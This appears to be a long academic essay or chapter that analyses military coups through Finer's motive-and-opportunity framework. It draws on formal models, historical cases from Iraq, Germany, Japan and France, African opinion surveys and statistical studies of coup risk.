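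In a power vacuum there is hardly any organised political movement, or even much political opinion, so nothing prevents soldiers from doing as they please. Finer thought this situation was disappearing as industry and Western ideas spread, and he took most of his examples from the past, including Peru and Venezuela up to about 1920. His most detailed example is again Iraq, this time from 1936 to 1941, where rival politicians and ambitious officers were both only loosely grouped. A clique of politicians would join a clique of officers to take office, and then another such pair would combine to throw them out. Finer says this would have gone on indefinitely if Britain had not intervened in 1941.

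This last type fits awkwardly under dependence. The Iraqi politicians of the 1930s needed officers' help to defeat their rivals, but no uprising threatened them all. The army had an opportunity to intervene because hardly anyone would resist it. By the 1950s the towns had a large, angry public, so a junta that replaced the old rulers could expect popular as well as military support, but it would also have to deal with that public afterwards.

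### Whether greater threats make coups likelier

All these governments faced some form of the guardianship dilemma, since a ruler who keeps his army too weak to overthrow him also leaves it too weak to protect him. The usual inference is that graver threats raise a ruler's risk of a coup, because they force him to arm his soldiers better. Finer's account of dependence suggests the same. Three more recent arguments each modify that inference, but they conflict with one another.

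Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, considers dictators who must deter the people they exclude from power. If the opposition is large, organised and potentially violent, only the army can defeat it, so the army can demand concessions such as more autonomy. Officers may then intervene if they think the ruler has broken the bargain. In this model military intervention is most likely when the opposition poses an intermediate threat, and Svolik reports that data from many countries support this. A ruler who faces little opposition can keep the army too weak to bargain. One who faces overwhelming opposition has to give the soldiers what they want, so they have no need to intervene. Between these extremes both sides have bargaining power, and either may push too far.

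Finer would probably not count the last part of that curve as a decline in intervention, because an army that gets everything it asks for from a ruler who is afraid to refuse has imposed its policies by pressure, as the German generals did in 1917. Svolik's result is better read as a claim about open intervention.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that the usual inference is incomplete because a general who seizes power inherits the government's enemies. In their model, a ruler gives a general an army of a certain size, and the general either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Outcomes for the general range from 0, if he is dead or in prison, to 1, if he rules. A loyal general keeps a benefit *b*, between 0 and 1, if the army defeats the external threat, which it does with probability *t*. Loyalty is therefore worth *b* × *t*. A general who rebels bears a cost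 *c* and must defeat the ruler's guards, with probability *g*, before he faces the same threat. Rebellion is therefore worth *g* × *t* − *c*, and he rebels only if *t* × (*g* − *b*) is greater than *c*. A graver threat lowers *t* but not *c*, which makes this condition harder to meet.

The army's chance of winning any fight is its strength (its resources multiplied by the general's competence) divided by the combined strength of both sides. For their graphs, McMahon and Slantchev set *b* at 0.25 and *c* at 0.30 and make the general 16 times as competent as the ruler. If he has a fifth of the resources of the ruler's guards, his strength is 3.2 against their 1, and he would beat them about 76 per cent of the time. If the external threat is as strong as the guards, a coup is worth about 0.28 to him and loyalty about 0.19, so he rebels. If the threat is four times as strong as the guards, his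 chance of defeating it falls to 44 per cent. A coup is then worth 0.04 and loyalty 0.11, so he stays loyal.

A ruler who knows that the threat is small can cut this army by about a third, and the general will no longer find a coup worthwhile. With full information, a ruler can always prevent a coup, although sometimes only by weakening the army. Problems arise when the general knows how large the threat is and the ruler does not. If she wrongly assumes that it is small, the reduced army is loyal but has only a 35 per cent chance against the larger threat. If she wrongly assumes that it is large and arms the general accordingly, he overthrows her. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the danger of a coup comes from disagreement between rulers and soldiers about how serious a threat is, not from the threat itself.

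McMahon and Slantchev expect such disagreement to be greatest in a long peace, when every threat is hypothetical, and smallest in a long war. This fits two statistical studies they discuss. They cite Piplani and Talmadge (2015) for the finding that coups are less likely in wartime, and Arbatli and Arbatli (2014) found the same for international crises. However, these findings have simpler explanations. An army at the front has less chance to march on its own capital, and plotters cannot be sure who would join them.

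These findings do not necessarily contradict Finer, who lists war first among the opportunities, because the studies count coups and he was writing about intervention more broadly. Hindenburg and Ludendorff, for example, dominated Germany for two years without staging a coup. They also had some reason not to take over the government, because whoever held it would have to end the war.

One of McMahon and Slantchev's own examples is harder for their model to explain. In March 2012 soldiers overthrew the president of Mali during a Tuareg rebellion, which the new rulers then had to face. McMahon and Slantchev cite the coup to show that threats remain after a government falls, but their model predicts that the army will stay loyal when a threat is this serious and obvious. They assume that the army fights equally well whoever governs, but the mutineers in Mali complained that the government had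 sent them to fight without adequate weapons. Officers who think the president is losing the war may expect a coup to improve their chances against the enemy, so a graver threat would give them more reason to act. Burkina Faso's two coups in 2022 also came during a war the government was losing.

McMahon and Slantchev also assume that every general would like to rule if a coup carried no risk. In Finer's terms, they give every general a motive and examine only opportunity and its risks, so their model does not apply to armies that do not want power.

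Jack Paine, another political scientist, argued in 2022 that both the older theories and the idea that strong threats lead rulers to favour competent armies leave out a second kind of disloyalty, in which soldiers stand aside while a popular uprising or a rebellion overthrows the ruler. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to fight hard for the old one. On this view, a dictator worries more that a capable army will fail to defend him than that it will stage a coup, and so has much less reason to want one. Iran in 1979 partly fits this argument, since the Shah's large and well-equipped army declared neutrality. But the new regime shot several of the army's generals within days, so any of them who had expected to survive the revolution were wrong.

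The three arguments disagree about how a growing threat affects the risk of intervention. For Svolik it first raises the risk and then lowers it. For McMahon and Slantchev it lowers the risk if everyone recognises the threat, but raises it if only the soldiers know how large the threat is. For Paine the effect depends on what would happen to the army if the rebels won. Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of threat each has in mind. Svolik and Paine mainly discuss mass opposition at home, which the army might join or tolerate, while McMahon and Slantchev treat a foreign invasion and a domestic rebellion alike. An invader is likely to destroy or disarm the army, but a crowd in the capital may want only the president's resignation, so foreign threats plausibly keep soldiers loyal more reliably than domestic ones.

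### Popular armies and unpopular governments

The second kind of opportunity comes from public opinion. Finer does not try to explain why armies become popular, because he thinks the causes vary too much. The French army's reputation changed several times in one century. The wealthy, who had looked down on it after 1815, came to love it after 1848, when it protected them from the insurgent workers of Paris. After the defeat of 1870, conservatives and progressives alike admired it for about twenty years, until the Dreyfus affair made many of them hate it again. This is not quite consistent with Finer's claim a few pages earlier that fear of Germany had made the pre-war army sacred to the entire population.

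Finer thinks the government's reputation matters more. People who have never lived under military rule tend to imagine soldiers as austere, brisk and honest, and every scandal among the politicians sharpens the contrast. When Primo de Rivera seized power in Spain in 1923, a parliamentary inquiry into the army's disaster in Morocco was about to report. Finer believes that the general acted, or at least chose his moment, to suppress the inquiry. The public still greeted him with wild enthusiasm because they were so tired of the politicians he removed. His manifesto listed murdered priests and employers, unpunished robberies, a falling currency, corrupt customs officials and separatist propaganda, and Finer comments that enough of it was true to explain his easy success.

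In Pakistan in 1958 the army had a reputation for efficiency and honesty, while politicians were discredited, partly by their own conduct. During a brawl in the East Pakistan assembly, members killed the deputy speaker. Guy Wint, a British writer whose account Finer uses, says that the politicians withdrew when General Ayub Khan took over because they knew that almost nobody would support them against the army. An army's popularity helps plotters because it lowers the chance that anyone will call a strike, defend a ministry or order loyal troops to fight.

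The popularity that helps soldiers take power does not last. Finer notes that educated Pakistanis were increasingly disenchanted with Ayub Khan within about four years, and that the same was happening in Sudan. Popularity helps soldiers much less in keeping power, because once they govern, people blame them for prices and corruption.

The evidence for popularity is also often poor. Plotters say that the nation called for them, and disagreeing after a coup is risky. Finer points to another difficulty when he writes that civilian mismanagement gives soldiers "the opportunity, the motive and subsequently the pretext". The same corrupt government can anger officers, weaken public resistance and give the officers a justification to use in their first broadcast. Separating opportunity from motive in such a case requires evidence of what both the public and the officers thought.

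### How many Africans would accept a takeover

Finer argues that the only unpredictable opportunities for intervention come from wars and other external shocks, while domestic ones arise where political culture is low. He judges political culture by whether people broadly accept the procedures for transferring power, whether they agree on who holds sovereign authority, and whether they belong in large numbers to strong parties, unions, churches and other associations. Where these conditions are met, soldiers have few opportunities to intervene and little support. Finer had to assess political culture from history and general impressions, so he risked calling it low because a country had had coups. Opinion surveys now provide some independent evidence on the first two criteria.

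The most direct figures come from Afrobarometer, a non-partisan network that surveys public opinion across Africa. Between 2021 and 2023, it first asked people in 39 countries to choose whether the armed forces should never intervene in politics or may legitimately take control when elected leaders "abuse power for their own ends". *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) reports that 54 per cent would accept a takeover, rising to 58 per cent among those aged 18 to 25. Brookings (2024) reports 53 per cent, against 42 per cent who said never, and counts 23 countries where a majority would accept one.

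Graphic Online's *West Africa can end its rash of military coups* calculates the newest continent-wide figure, 51 per cent, from the 2024/25 survey in the 36 countries whose data were public. The small fall from the earlier survey may mean little, because the two surveys did not cover the same countries.

Far fewer people want soldiers to govern permanently. Mattes, Peeraullee and Visser (2026), in *Democracy*, report that 65 per cent of people in 38 countries rejected military rule in 2024/25. But in the countries Afrobarometer surveyed throughout the previous decade, opposition had fallen by 11 percentage points. They associate the weakening commitment to democracy with growing dissatisfaction with governments' performance, which fits Finer's view that armies benefit from civilians' failures. Yekple and Mitkov found that 56 per cent of those who opposed military rule would still accept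 a takeover against abusive leaders.

Madagascar is an example of this combination. In late 2024, according to Afrobarometer, 64 per cent of Malagasy rejected military rule, but 60 per cent would accept a takeover if leaders abused their power. If one happened, 45 per cent wanted civilian rule back as soon as possible, 35 per cent preferred a gradual transition, and 20 per cent would let the soldiers stay as long as they thought necessary. The army seized power in October 2025, after the survey, so the answers cannot be flattery of the new rulers or enthusiasm for a coup that had already succeeded.

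Brookings reports that 82 per cent of Malians would accept a takeover, the highest share in any country, and that opposition to military rule there had dropped by 46 points. These figures need more caution because soldiers had already taken power by the time of the survey. People may have been judging the rulers they had, or thinking about what was safe to tell an interviewer.

High public acceptance of military intervention does not produce a coup by itself. Afrobarometer's *Democracy On Shaky Ground in South Africa* reports that fewer than half of citizens oppose military rule, yet the South African army has never overthrown a government. Afrobarometer (2026) found that half the population of the Comoros would accept intervention against abusive leaders, but most people there would still want a return to civilian rule, either quickly or in stages.

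The survey question also does not specify who decides whether a leader has abused his power. A respondent may be thinking of a stolen election, but the officers who act will apply their own test and may count a cut in the military budget as abuse. The surveys suggest that plotters might expect weak resistance at the start in about half of these populations. They are much less informative about how long soldiers could stay in power, since most of the people who would accept a takeover also expect it to end.

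## How motive and opportunity combine

Finer closes his chapter on opportunity with a two-page discussion of what happens when soldiers have a disposition to intervene, an opportunity, both or neither.

| Disposition | Opportunity | What Finer expects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No intervention | Modern Sweden |
| Yes | Yes | Intervention | Iraq, July 1958 |
| No | Yes | Usually no intervention | Iraq, 1952, when General Mahmud gave up power |
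| Yes | No | A failed rising | Berlin, 1920; Algiers, April 1961 |

At this point in the book he gives no example of an army with neither motive nor opportunity, presumably because there are so many. He also gives no example of an army with both, though the Iraqi officers of 1958 clearly had both.

His claim that intervention needs both disposition and opportunity does not quite fit his treatment of armies that have only the disposition. If such armies launch risings that fail, the lack of opportunity did not stop them from trying. His definition of intervention removes most of the difficulty, because a failed rising does not replace any policies or people. The two conditions therefore explain successful intervention, while an army can attempt it with only the disposition and a belief, possibly mistaken, that it can work.

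Coup attempts and successful coups may also have different causes. In *Politics and the Russian Army*, the political scientist Brian Taylor reviews research showing that coups are at least as common in divided armies as in united ones, although cohesive armies hold power longer. He suggests that disunity may make attempts more frequent, while cohesion may make them more likely to succeed.

Finer mentions only the armies that tried to intervene and failed. Others with the same disposition must have judged their chances too poor to try, and they are much harder to find in the record.

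### Taking power without seeming to want it

Finer thinks disposition is on the whole the more important condition, because soldiers who do not want power will not take it. He lists some apparent exceptions.

In Pakistan in October 1958, President Iskander Mirza abolished the constitution and the political parties and put General Ayub Khan in charge of martial law. On 24 October Mirza made him prime minister, and four days later Mirza resigned and handed him all powers. In the official version, Ayub Khan reluctantly gave in to repeated pressure from the president. Finer adds in a footnote that Pakistanis told another story, in which the general pressed the president. Ayub Khan lent this story some support by saying on 10 October that the army would have had to act if the president had not.

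The official account in Burma was even more innocent. In September 1958 Prime Minister U Nu announced that he had invited the chief of staff, General Ne Win, to form a government that would arrange fair elections. Finer considers this at most a small part of the truth, because four days earlier the home minister had believed that the army was preparing a coup, which Ne Win denied. Ne Win returned power to civilians two years later, then overthrew them in March 1962.

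An observer who inferred Ne Win's motives from his conduct would have called him a reluctant caretaker in 1960 and a usurper in 1962. Both could be right, since people change their minds, but neither would have let the observer predict what he did next.

Soldiers sometimes also have to decide who governs without having sought the role. Taylor calls this military arbitration, in which several people claim to hold power and the army must choose whose orders to obey. His example is Ecuador's crisis of February 1997. He does not count such cases as intervention, because the soldiers did not independently decide to intervene. Finer's definition has no separate category for them, although an army that picks a president has affected who rules.

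### Berlin in 1920 and Tokyo in 1936

General Walther von Lüttwitz had clear warning that his coup would fail. In early 1920 the Allies sent Germany a list of alleged war criminals, which outraged the army, and Lüttwitz demanded that the government dissolve the National Assembly and hold elections. The president told Lüttwitz to obey or resign, and warned him that the army did not support him and that a move against the government would be met with a call for a general strike. But Lüttwitz had learned that he was about to lose command of the naval brigade his plan relied on, so he marched on Berlin while he still commanded it.

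The government fled, and Lüttwitz's civilian ally Wolfgang Kapp moved into the chancellery. No party leader supported him, civil servants began to resist, and the strike cut off Berlin's transport, light and food. Kapp had no manifesto ready, and one was typed too late for the morning papers. He fled abroad after five days.

The Japanese uprising of February 1936 took a similar course. Two infantry regiments and some of the Guards murdered several senior statesmen and occupied the centre of Tokyo. They then left a manifesto at each newspaper office and waited. No senior officer, prominent politician or crowd came out in support. After four days of stalemate, the Emperor's insistence that this was a mutiny forced them to surrender.

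Both armies soon gained power. In Japan the faction that preferred to control civilians from behind the scenes took over the army, and by 1940 the political parties had dissolved. After Kapp's failure, German generals went back to influence and threats, which worked well. An army can therefore have a good opportunity for one level of intervention and none for another. Finer attributes this to political culture. In countries such as interwar Germany and Japan, people disagreed about who should rule but broadly agreed that it should not be the army, so soldiers could bully a cabinet but could not replace it.

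### The French army in May 1958 and April 1961

France allows a closer comparison, because much the same army acted on much the same motive twice in three years, with opposite results. Finer counts three occasions between 1958 and 1961 when units in Algeria disobeyed the government in Paris, each time to keep Algeria French.

Some of these soldiers had family in Algeria or had served there for years, but Finer thinks the way the army fought mattered more. Officers had learned in Indochina that a revolutionary war is a contest for the population's loyalty. From 1956 they administered Algerian villages and ran newspapers, youth clubs and women's clubs, until in some regions they were almost the only public authority. They promised Muslims that France would stay and treat them as equals. If the army seemed likely to leave, villagers would make their peace with the National Liberation Front (FLN),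 the movement fighting for independence, and those who had trusted the army might be massacred. An officer could therefore see talk of negotiation as both a military disaster and a betrayal of people he had given his word to.

In 1958 the government in Paris had little authority left. According to France's army museum, the Musée de l'Armée, three governments fell between May 1957 and April 1958. Ifop's *De 1955 à 1959, l'évolution de l'opinion sur la situation en Algérie* (2018) reports polls from March 1957 in which 39 per cent of French people trusted the government to settle the Algerian problem and 30 per cent did not. By September, 26 per cent trusted it and 43 per cent did not.

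On 13 May 1958 European settlers in Algiers rose against Pierre Pflimlin, who was about to become prime minister and had mentioned the possibility of negotiating with the FLN. Generals Jacques Massu and Raoul Salan joined the settlers' committees, at first to control them and then to frighten the National Assembly into rejecting Pflimlin. When the Assembly confirmed him instead, Massu said they were done for. The generals then seized on a suggestion that they call for Charles de Gaulle, the wartime leader, who had been out of office for twelve years. A change of government was now their best hope of escaping punishment.

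De Gaulle announced that he was willing to take power, and civilian opinion began to move towards him. Finer stresses that it was only then that Salan openly broke the law by authorising a raid on Corsica, and that officers planned an operation to seize mainland France. The government's resistance crumbled, and President René Coty asked de Gaulle to form a government.

The settlers rose again in January 1960, after de Gaulle spoke about Algeria's future and dismissed Massu. The parachute regiments let them occupy government buildings but did not join them, and de Gaulle kept his policy.

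By April 1961 de Gaulle was preparing to negotiate with the nationalists. In the early hours of the 22nd, parachutists acting for four generals, Salan, Maurice Challe, Edmond Jouhaud and André Zeller, took the public buildings of Algiers without a struggle. Oran and Constantine joined the coup within hours. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *French citizens and soldiers nonviolently defend against Algerian putsch, 1961* puts the number of French soldiers in Algeria at about 500,000, with very few left in France.

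De Gaulle took emergency powers and broadcast an order: "I forbid all soldiers to obey the rebels". Ten million workers went on strike for an hour in support, and people prepared vehicles to block the runways against an airborne landing. Soldiers in Algeria heard the speech on transistor radios. Pilots flew more than half of the transport and fighter planes out of the colony, and others pretended that theirs had broken down, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Most loyal conscripts stayed in their barracks and ignored the rebels' orders. The commander of the French forces in Germany declared his support for the government. The revolt was over within five days.

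#### What had changed

De Gaulle had far more authority than Pflimlin. In the referendum of 8 January 1961, 75 per cent of valid votes backed his Algerian policy. Ifop's *Accords d'Evian* (2018) reports that confidence in him rose further during the revolt, when support for talks with the FLN reached three quarters. The 1958 constitution also gave the president emergency powers that no Fourth Republic prime minister had held.

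In 1958 the generals could put forward de Gaulle, a popular civilian whose intentions were vague enough to attract people who wanted opposite things. The army thought he would keep Algeria, but in an Ifop poll that August, two months after he took office, 41 per cent of French respondents said Algeria would have to become independent and 36 per cent disagreed. He could not keep the support of both groups indefinitely. By 1961 he had disappointed the officers, and they had no other politician of his stature to put forward.

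The two actions also had different aims. In 1958 the generals used threats to change the government in Paris, which Finer would call blackmail leading to displacement. In 1961 four generals openly seized state authority in Algeria. Their position within the army was also weaker, because all four had retired from active service, whereas Salan had been commander-in-chief in 1958. They depended on serving officers to bring their units over, and those officers depended on conscripts who had never felt as strongly about Algeria as the regulars did.

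Finer also says that civilians began the 1958 revolt and that, apart from a couple of settler leaders, none joined the one in 1961. The second claim goes too far. Mitsuishi, in *De Gaulle’s ‘victoire du transistor’ of 1961 against Generals’ Putsch*, writes that European settlers strongly backed the putsch, and the Small Wars Journal describes thousands of them gathering in the centre of Algiers to cheer the generals. The settlers favoured the army both times, but the generals found support in mainland France only in 1958.

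The motive also changed somewhat between 1958 and 1961. Finer writes that "in 1958 at least" soldiers of every kind shared the feeling that France must stay in Algeria, which suggests that fewer felt this way later. The officers of 1961 were also angry with de Gaulle, whom the army had helped to install. The comparison is still good evidence that opportunity matters, because the motive of the most committed officers had probably grown stronger by the time they failed. It cannot show how much de Gaulle's popularity, the conscripts and the four generals' lack of commands each contributed to the different outcome, since all of these changed together.

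### Intervention as a choice under risk

Finer treats each condition as either present or absent, but he also believes that most soldiers make some calculation before they act. A simple formula shows what that calculation involves. Let *p* be the chance of success, *V* the value officers put on winning, *L* their loss if they fail, and *S* the value to them of staying put. They act when

*p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > *S*

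The left side is the average result of trying. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest chance of success that officers will accept:

*p* > (*S* + *L*) ÷ (*V* + *L*)

Suppose *V* is 10, and *L* is 20 because failure may mean prison or death. Officers indifferent to the status quo (*S* = 0) need a chance of success above 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. If a grievance lowers *S* to −4, they need a chance above only 16 ÷ 30, or 0.53. The units are arbitrary, and nobody can measure these values for a real officer, but the formula shows how the conditions interact.

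| Officers' situation | V | L | S | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content with things as they are | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Indifferent | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Aggrieved | 10 | 20 | −4 | 0.53 |
| Already compromised | 10 | 20 | −15 | 0.17 |
| Indifferent, but expecting leniency if they fail | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.33 |

Motive and opportunity therefore trade off. Angry officers will accept worse odds, and officers with only a mild wish for power may act if success looks nearly certain. A yes-or-no test does not distinguish the officer who needs a 0.53 chance of success from the one who needs 0.80, although a modest crisis might prompt only the first to act.

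Massu and Salan were close to the compromised case after the Assembly confirmed Pflimlin, because they faced punishment if they backed down and so had much less to lose by going on. Lüttwitz instead faced a deadline, since he would have no second chance once he lost the naval brigade. This made waiting less attractive but did not improve his odds of success.

How much plotters lose if they fail also varies. Finer notes that Japan executed the ringleaders of the 1936 mutiny, "unlike previous plotters". If officers had come to expect mild treatment, they could reasonably have accepted worse odds than they otherwise would have.

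General José Sanjurjo, who led a rising against the Spanish Republic in 1932, is a harder case. Finer says he knew it would fail but felt honour-bound to try. The formula fits his case only if doing nothing would have felt worse than defeat, so that *S* was below −*L*. Officers who would gain nothing from winning and do not mind the status quo will not act even if success is certain. In this version of the model, some motive is therefore always necessary, but opportunity is not if an officer is desperate enough. This supports Finer's view that disposition matters more, at least for attempts.

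Officers who believe in civil supremacy think intervention is wrong, which makes it worse for them by the same amount whether it succeeds or fails. If that amount is 10 in the example, indifferent officers will not act even when they are sure to succeed. Aggrieved officers with the same belief would need a chance of success of about 0.87. Unlike fear, the belief can restrain officers even when success is certain, though a severe enough grievance can overcome it.

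Soldiers can also choose how far to intervene. Suppose that threatening a cabinet offers a smaller prize than seizing power, say 6, but has a 70 per cent chance of success and a loss of only 5 if it fails. The threat is worth 2.7 on average, compared with −5 for a seizure of power with even odds at the values used above. Officers in this position would threaten the cabinet but leave it in place, as the German and Japanese armies mostly did.

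### The army is not one person

The formula describes one decision-maker, but a coup requires many people to act. Taylor cites a count of more than 350 coup attempts between 1945 and 1985. He considers the standard objection that coups should hardly ever happen, because each person can let others take the risk and still share the benefits. He explains that plotters can overcome this problem because they are few, can give orders, and can reserve the spoils for those who join them.

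Taylor reports the economist Gordon Tullock's argument that staying neutral during a coup is the worst choice for officers outside the plot, because the winners will punish it. In Tullock's view, an officer should work out which side will win and join it early enough to earn a reward. If everyone reasons this way, the coup's chance of success depends largely on what officers expect one another to do.

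The events in Algeria support only part of this argument. Many generals there did not openly back either side in 1961, and most loyal conscripts stayed in barracks, so plenty of people thought waiting was safer than Tullock did. But his reasoning helps explain why de Gaulle's broadcast was so effective. De Gaulle told soldiers what to do, and each soldier knew that the others had heard the same order. Units that had joined the rebels under pressure could now expect others to go back with them.

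### Inferring motives from what soldiers did

If an observer infers a general's motive from whether he took power, as Finer may have done with Mahmud, no outcome could prove the explanation wrong. Taylor makes the same complaint about the theory that officers pursue their own interests, which can account for any outcome once it has happened. The formula has the same problem, since Sanjurjo fits it only because he was assigned a very low value of *S* after the fact.

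Judgments about opportunity can be circular too. Finer puts the Algiers revolt among the cases with no opportunity, yet he writes that the government's situation on 22 April "seemed desperate", that there seemed to be nothing to stop an airborne invasion, and that the generals' delay "was fatal". If a quicker move might have worked, the generals had some opportunity, and Finer has classified the case by its result.

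As with motive, the remedy is to judge opportunity by evidence from before the event. The referendum of January 1961 is such evidence, because it took place more than three months before the putsch and the generals could have read the result as a warning. They could have had no comparable evidence of how the conscripts would behave, because the conscripts had never had to choose between their officers and a president who spoke to them directly.

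Evidence of motive is usually later and worse than evidence of opportunity, because officers and observers often speak only after the event. Needler lists four ways to study coups. One examines motives, and the others compare regions, countries or periods. Researchers can use these comparisons to find the conditions in which coups are common without guessing what officers wanted, but the comparisons cannot show that motive matters, which is half of Finer's claim.

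Plots that fail early can help in studying motive, because the plotters never held power and nobody can infer their motives from how they used it. One example is the Sri Lankan plot of January 1962, whose members Horowitz interviewed. *Reviewing Horowitz's Analysis of the Aborted Coup D'etat of January 1962* (Roberts 2023) begins with the general election of 1956, six years before the plot. Starting with what had changed in the country, and then asking how the officers saw those changes, is safer than working backwards from the conspiracy.

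Researchers also need to study armies that did not intervene. Taylor criticises much of the literature for examining coups and ignoring the far more common cases in which soldiers stayed out of politics. If every angry army in a sample staged a coup, the sample may have left out angry armies that did not stage one.

### When one condition produces the other

The separate effects of motive and opportunity would be hard to measure even with perfect evidence, because the same event often changes both. For example, government corruption can anger officers and also reduce public support for the government.

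Suppose that officers with the values used above begin with no grievance and a 50 per cent chance of success. A crisis then raises their chance to 60 per cent and lowers *S* to −4. The better odds alone would not make a coup worthwhile, since officers without a grievance need a 67 per cent chance. The grievance alone would not be enough either, because they would need 53 per cent and have only 50. Together the two changes are enough. An observer would see only a crisis followed by a coup, and could not tell how much each change had contributed.

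Finer's model is hard to test. Only cases in which motive is present without opportunity, or opportunity without motive, can distinguish it from a theory with only one condition. If weak governments tend to produce both, and strong governments neither, there will be few such cases.

Before the Algiers revolt of 1961, de Gaulle's authority let him open negotiations that a weaker government might not have survived, and those negotiations enraged the officers who led the revolt. The same authority brought the public and most of the army to his side when they rebelled. In 1958, by contrast, the weakness of the Fourth Republic had fed the army's contempt for politicians and made the politicians easy to intimidate.

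Soldiers with a motive to intervene may also create their own opportunity, as the Spanish officers' committees did before 1923. In France the raid on Corsica and the plan to seize the mainland made civil war seem possible, and de Gaulle attracted support as the man who could prevent it.

Governments that try to reduce the opportunity for a coup can also strengthen the motive. They commonly build up a presidential guard or paramilitary police as a counterweight to the army. Taylor points out that this makes plotting harder but also threatens the army's interests. Officers with no grievance might have a 70 per cent chance of success, just enough to make a coup worthwhile. A new guard that cuts their chance to 60 per cent should deter them. But if they resent the guard enough to lower *S* to −4, they need only a 53 per cent chance, and the coup is worthwhile again.

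The guard may reduce their chance by less than that. Taylor cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who as of the late 1970s had found no case in which a paramilitary force defended the government once a coup was under way.

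## Tests of the two conditions on later coups

Most statistical research on coups is about which countries have them. Only a few researchers have tried to measure soldiers' reasons for acting separately from their chances of success, and they disagree about what counts as evidence of each.

### Lasting risk and short-term triggers

Belkin and Schofer (2003), in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, object that Finer's idea of opportunity covers two different situations. An army may lack the opportunity for a coup because independent institutions would defend the government, as in the United States. It may also lack it because the ruler has bought off his officers, filled the ranks with members of a loyal group and set rival forces to watch one another, as Hafez al-Asad did in Syria. Political scientists call such precautions coup-proofing. When Belkin and Schofer wrote, neither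 Syria nor France had had a successful coup for more than thirty years, but specialists would have agreed that Syria was in much greater danger of one. If its rulers had dropped their precautions, conspiracies would probably have followed.

The objection is fair. Finer traced domestic opportunities to political culture, which changes slowly, but he did not distinguish a secure government from a vulnerable one that guards itself well.

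Belkin and Schofer separate lasting causes of coups from triggers. They compare lasting causes to high cholesterol, which raises the long-term risk of a heart attack, and triggers to the stressful event that brings one on. They class officers' grievances as triggers, because grievances can change suddenly and can lead to coups only in countries that are already vulnerable. This gives motive a smaller role than in Finer's model, where soldiers with a strong enough motive may act even when they are bound to fail.

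Their index of lasting risk has three parts. The first is the strength of civil society, measured by a country's memberships in international non-governmental organisations because domestic figures do not exist for every country. The second is legitimacy, measured by how openly and regularly political groups compete for influence. The third is whether the country has had a successful coup in the past ten years. They put the parts on a common scale, added them up for 167 states between 1960 and 2000, and divided the resulting 5,463 country-years into quarters.

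| Quarter of the risk index | Coups and attempts | Country-years | Coups and attempts per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 7 | 1,366 | 0.5 |
| Second | 46 | 1,365 | 3.4 |
| Third | 76 | 1,363 | 5.6 |
| Highest | 198 | 1,369 | 14.5 |

The difference between the top and bottom quarters is very large. Past coups are part of the index, which explains some of the difference, but the index also helped to predict countries' first coups. The list of events omits at least one important case, the Algiers revolt of 1961, which is Finer's best example of officers who had a motive but no opportunity. It shows no coups or attempts in France in the 41 years from 1960.

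Even a good measure of lasting risk predicts coups poorly in any particular year. Belkin and Schofer's fullest model also includes wealth, region, domestic unrest, recent war and whether soldiers already govern. When they used it to flag every country-year with an estimated risk above 8 per cent, they caught two thirds of the coups and attempts, but 78 per cent of the flagged country-years had neither. They tested the model on the same data they used to build it, so it would probably do worse at forecasting new coups.

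The study does not test motive. It leaves out officers' grievances because nobody can measure them for every country. Protests were also a problem because the records sometimes give only the year, so a riot in the same year as a coup may have come after it.

Monthly data reduce that problem. In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) used a type of model that separately estimates whether a country is at risk and when a change is likely. Slow-changing features such as wealth and regime type help estimate the risk, while rising protest or conflict inside the government helps estimate the timing. Only about a third of their 45 cases between March 2001 and March 2014 were classic military coups, and the others included popular revolts and rebellions.

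A forecast from early May 2014 listed Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Yemen, Egypt and Thailand as the countries most at risk between April and September. Thailand's army seized power on 22 May, and none of the other four had a military coup in those months. This is a respectable result for such rare events, but protest and infighting could give soldiers a motive, an opportunity or both, so a correct forecast does not test Finer's two conditions separately.

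### Willingness and ability

Jonathan Powell, who worked with Clayton Thyne on the list of coups described earlier, tests the two conditions in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012). He divides coup-proofing into methods that make soldiers less willing to attempt a coup and methods that make them less able to organise one. Spending more on the army should make soldiers more content. Counterbalancing, which means dividing the armed forces into rival organisations, should make it harder for plotters to coordinate.

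Powell measured the first method by military spending, including spending per soldier, and the second by the "effective number" of military organisations, which takes their size into account. Two equal forces count as 2, but an army with 90 per cent of the troops and a guard with 10 per cent count as only about 1.2, because the guard could do little to stop the army.

He then jointly estimated whether soldiers attempted a coup and whether the attempt succeeded, using a global sample from 1961 to 2000. Studying only recorded attempts could mislead, because plotters who expect to fail often do not try.

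Powell found that both methods deterred attempts and that characteristics of the military mattered far more than economic conditions. This is the most direct statistical support for the idea that willingness and ability both count. But he measured willingness by what a government gave its soldiers, and a well-paid army may still resent the president's foreign policy. Money also affects both conditions, since a better equipped and trained army should be more likely to succeed if it rebels.

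Purges have a similar double effect. In his doctoral dissertation, *Coups and Conflict*, Powell (2012) argues that replacing suspect officers with loyal ones makes the army less willing to rebel and less able to, because the replacements are often less competent. He expects purges to prevent coups. That may be true once a purge is complete, but in Syria in 1954 General Shishakli's purge helped provoke the officers who overthrew him.

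The dissertation also compares cases where the motive looks the same but the result differs. In Honduras in 2009, soldiers removed President Manuel Zelaya after he tried to abolish presidential term limits. In Niger in 2010, soldiers removed President Mamadou Tandja after he abolished them. Ecuador had loosened its term limit the year before Zelaya fell, and Nicaragua abolished its limits within six months of his removal. Chad and Algeria had abolished theirs before Tandja fell. None of these four countries' presidents lost power to a coup. Powell concludes that countries differ mainly in how easily plotters can organise.

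This comparison is weaker than it looks because Powell matched the cases on what the presidents did, but not on how the officers felt about it. Nicaraguan officers may not have minded a longer presidency.

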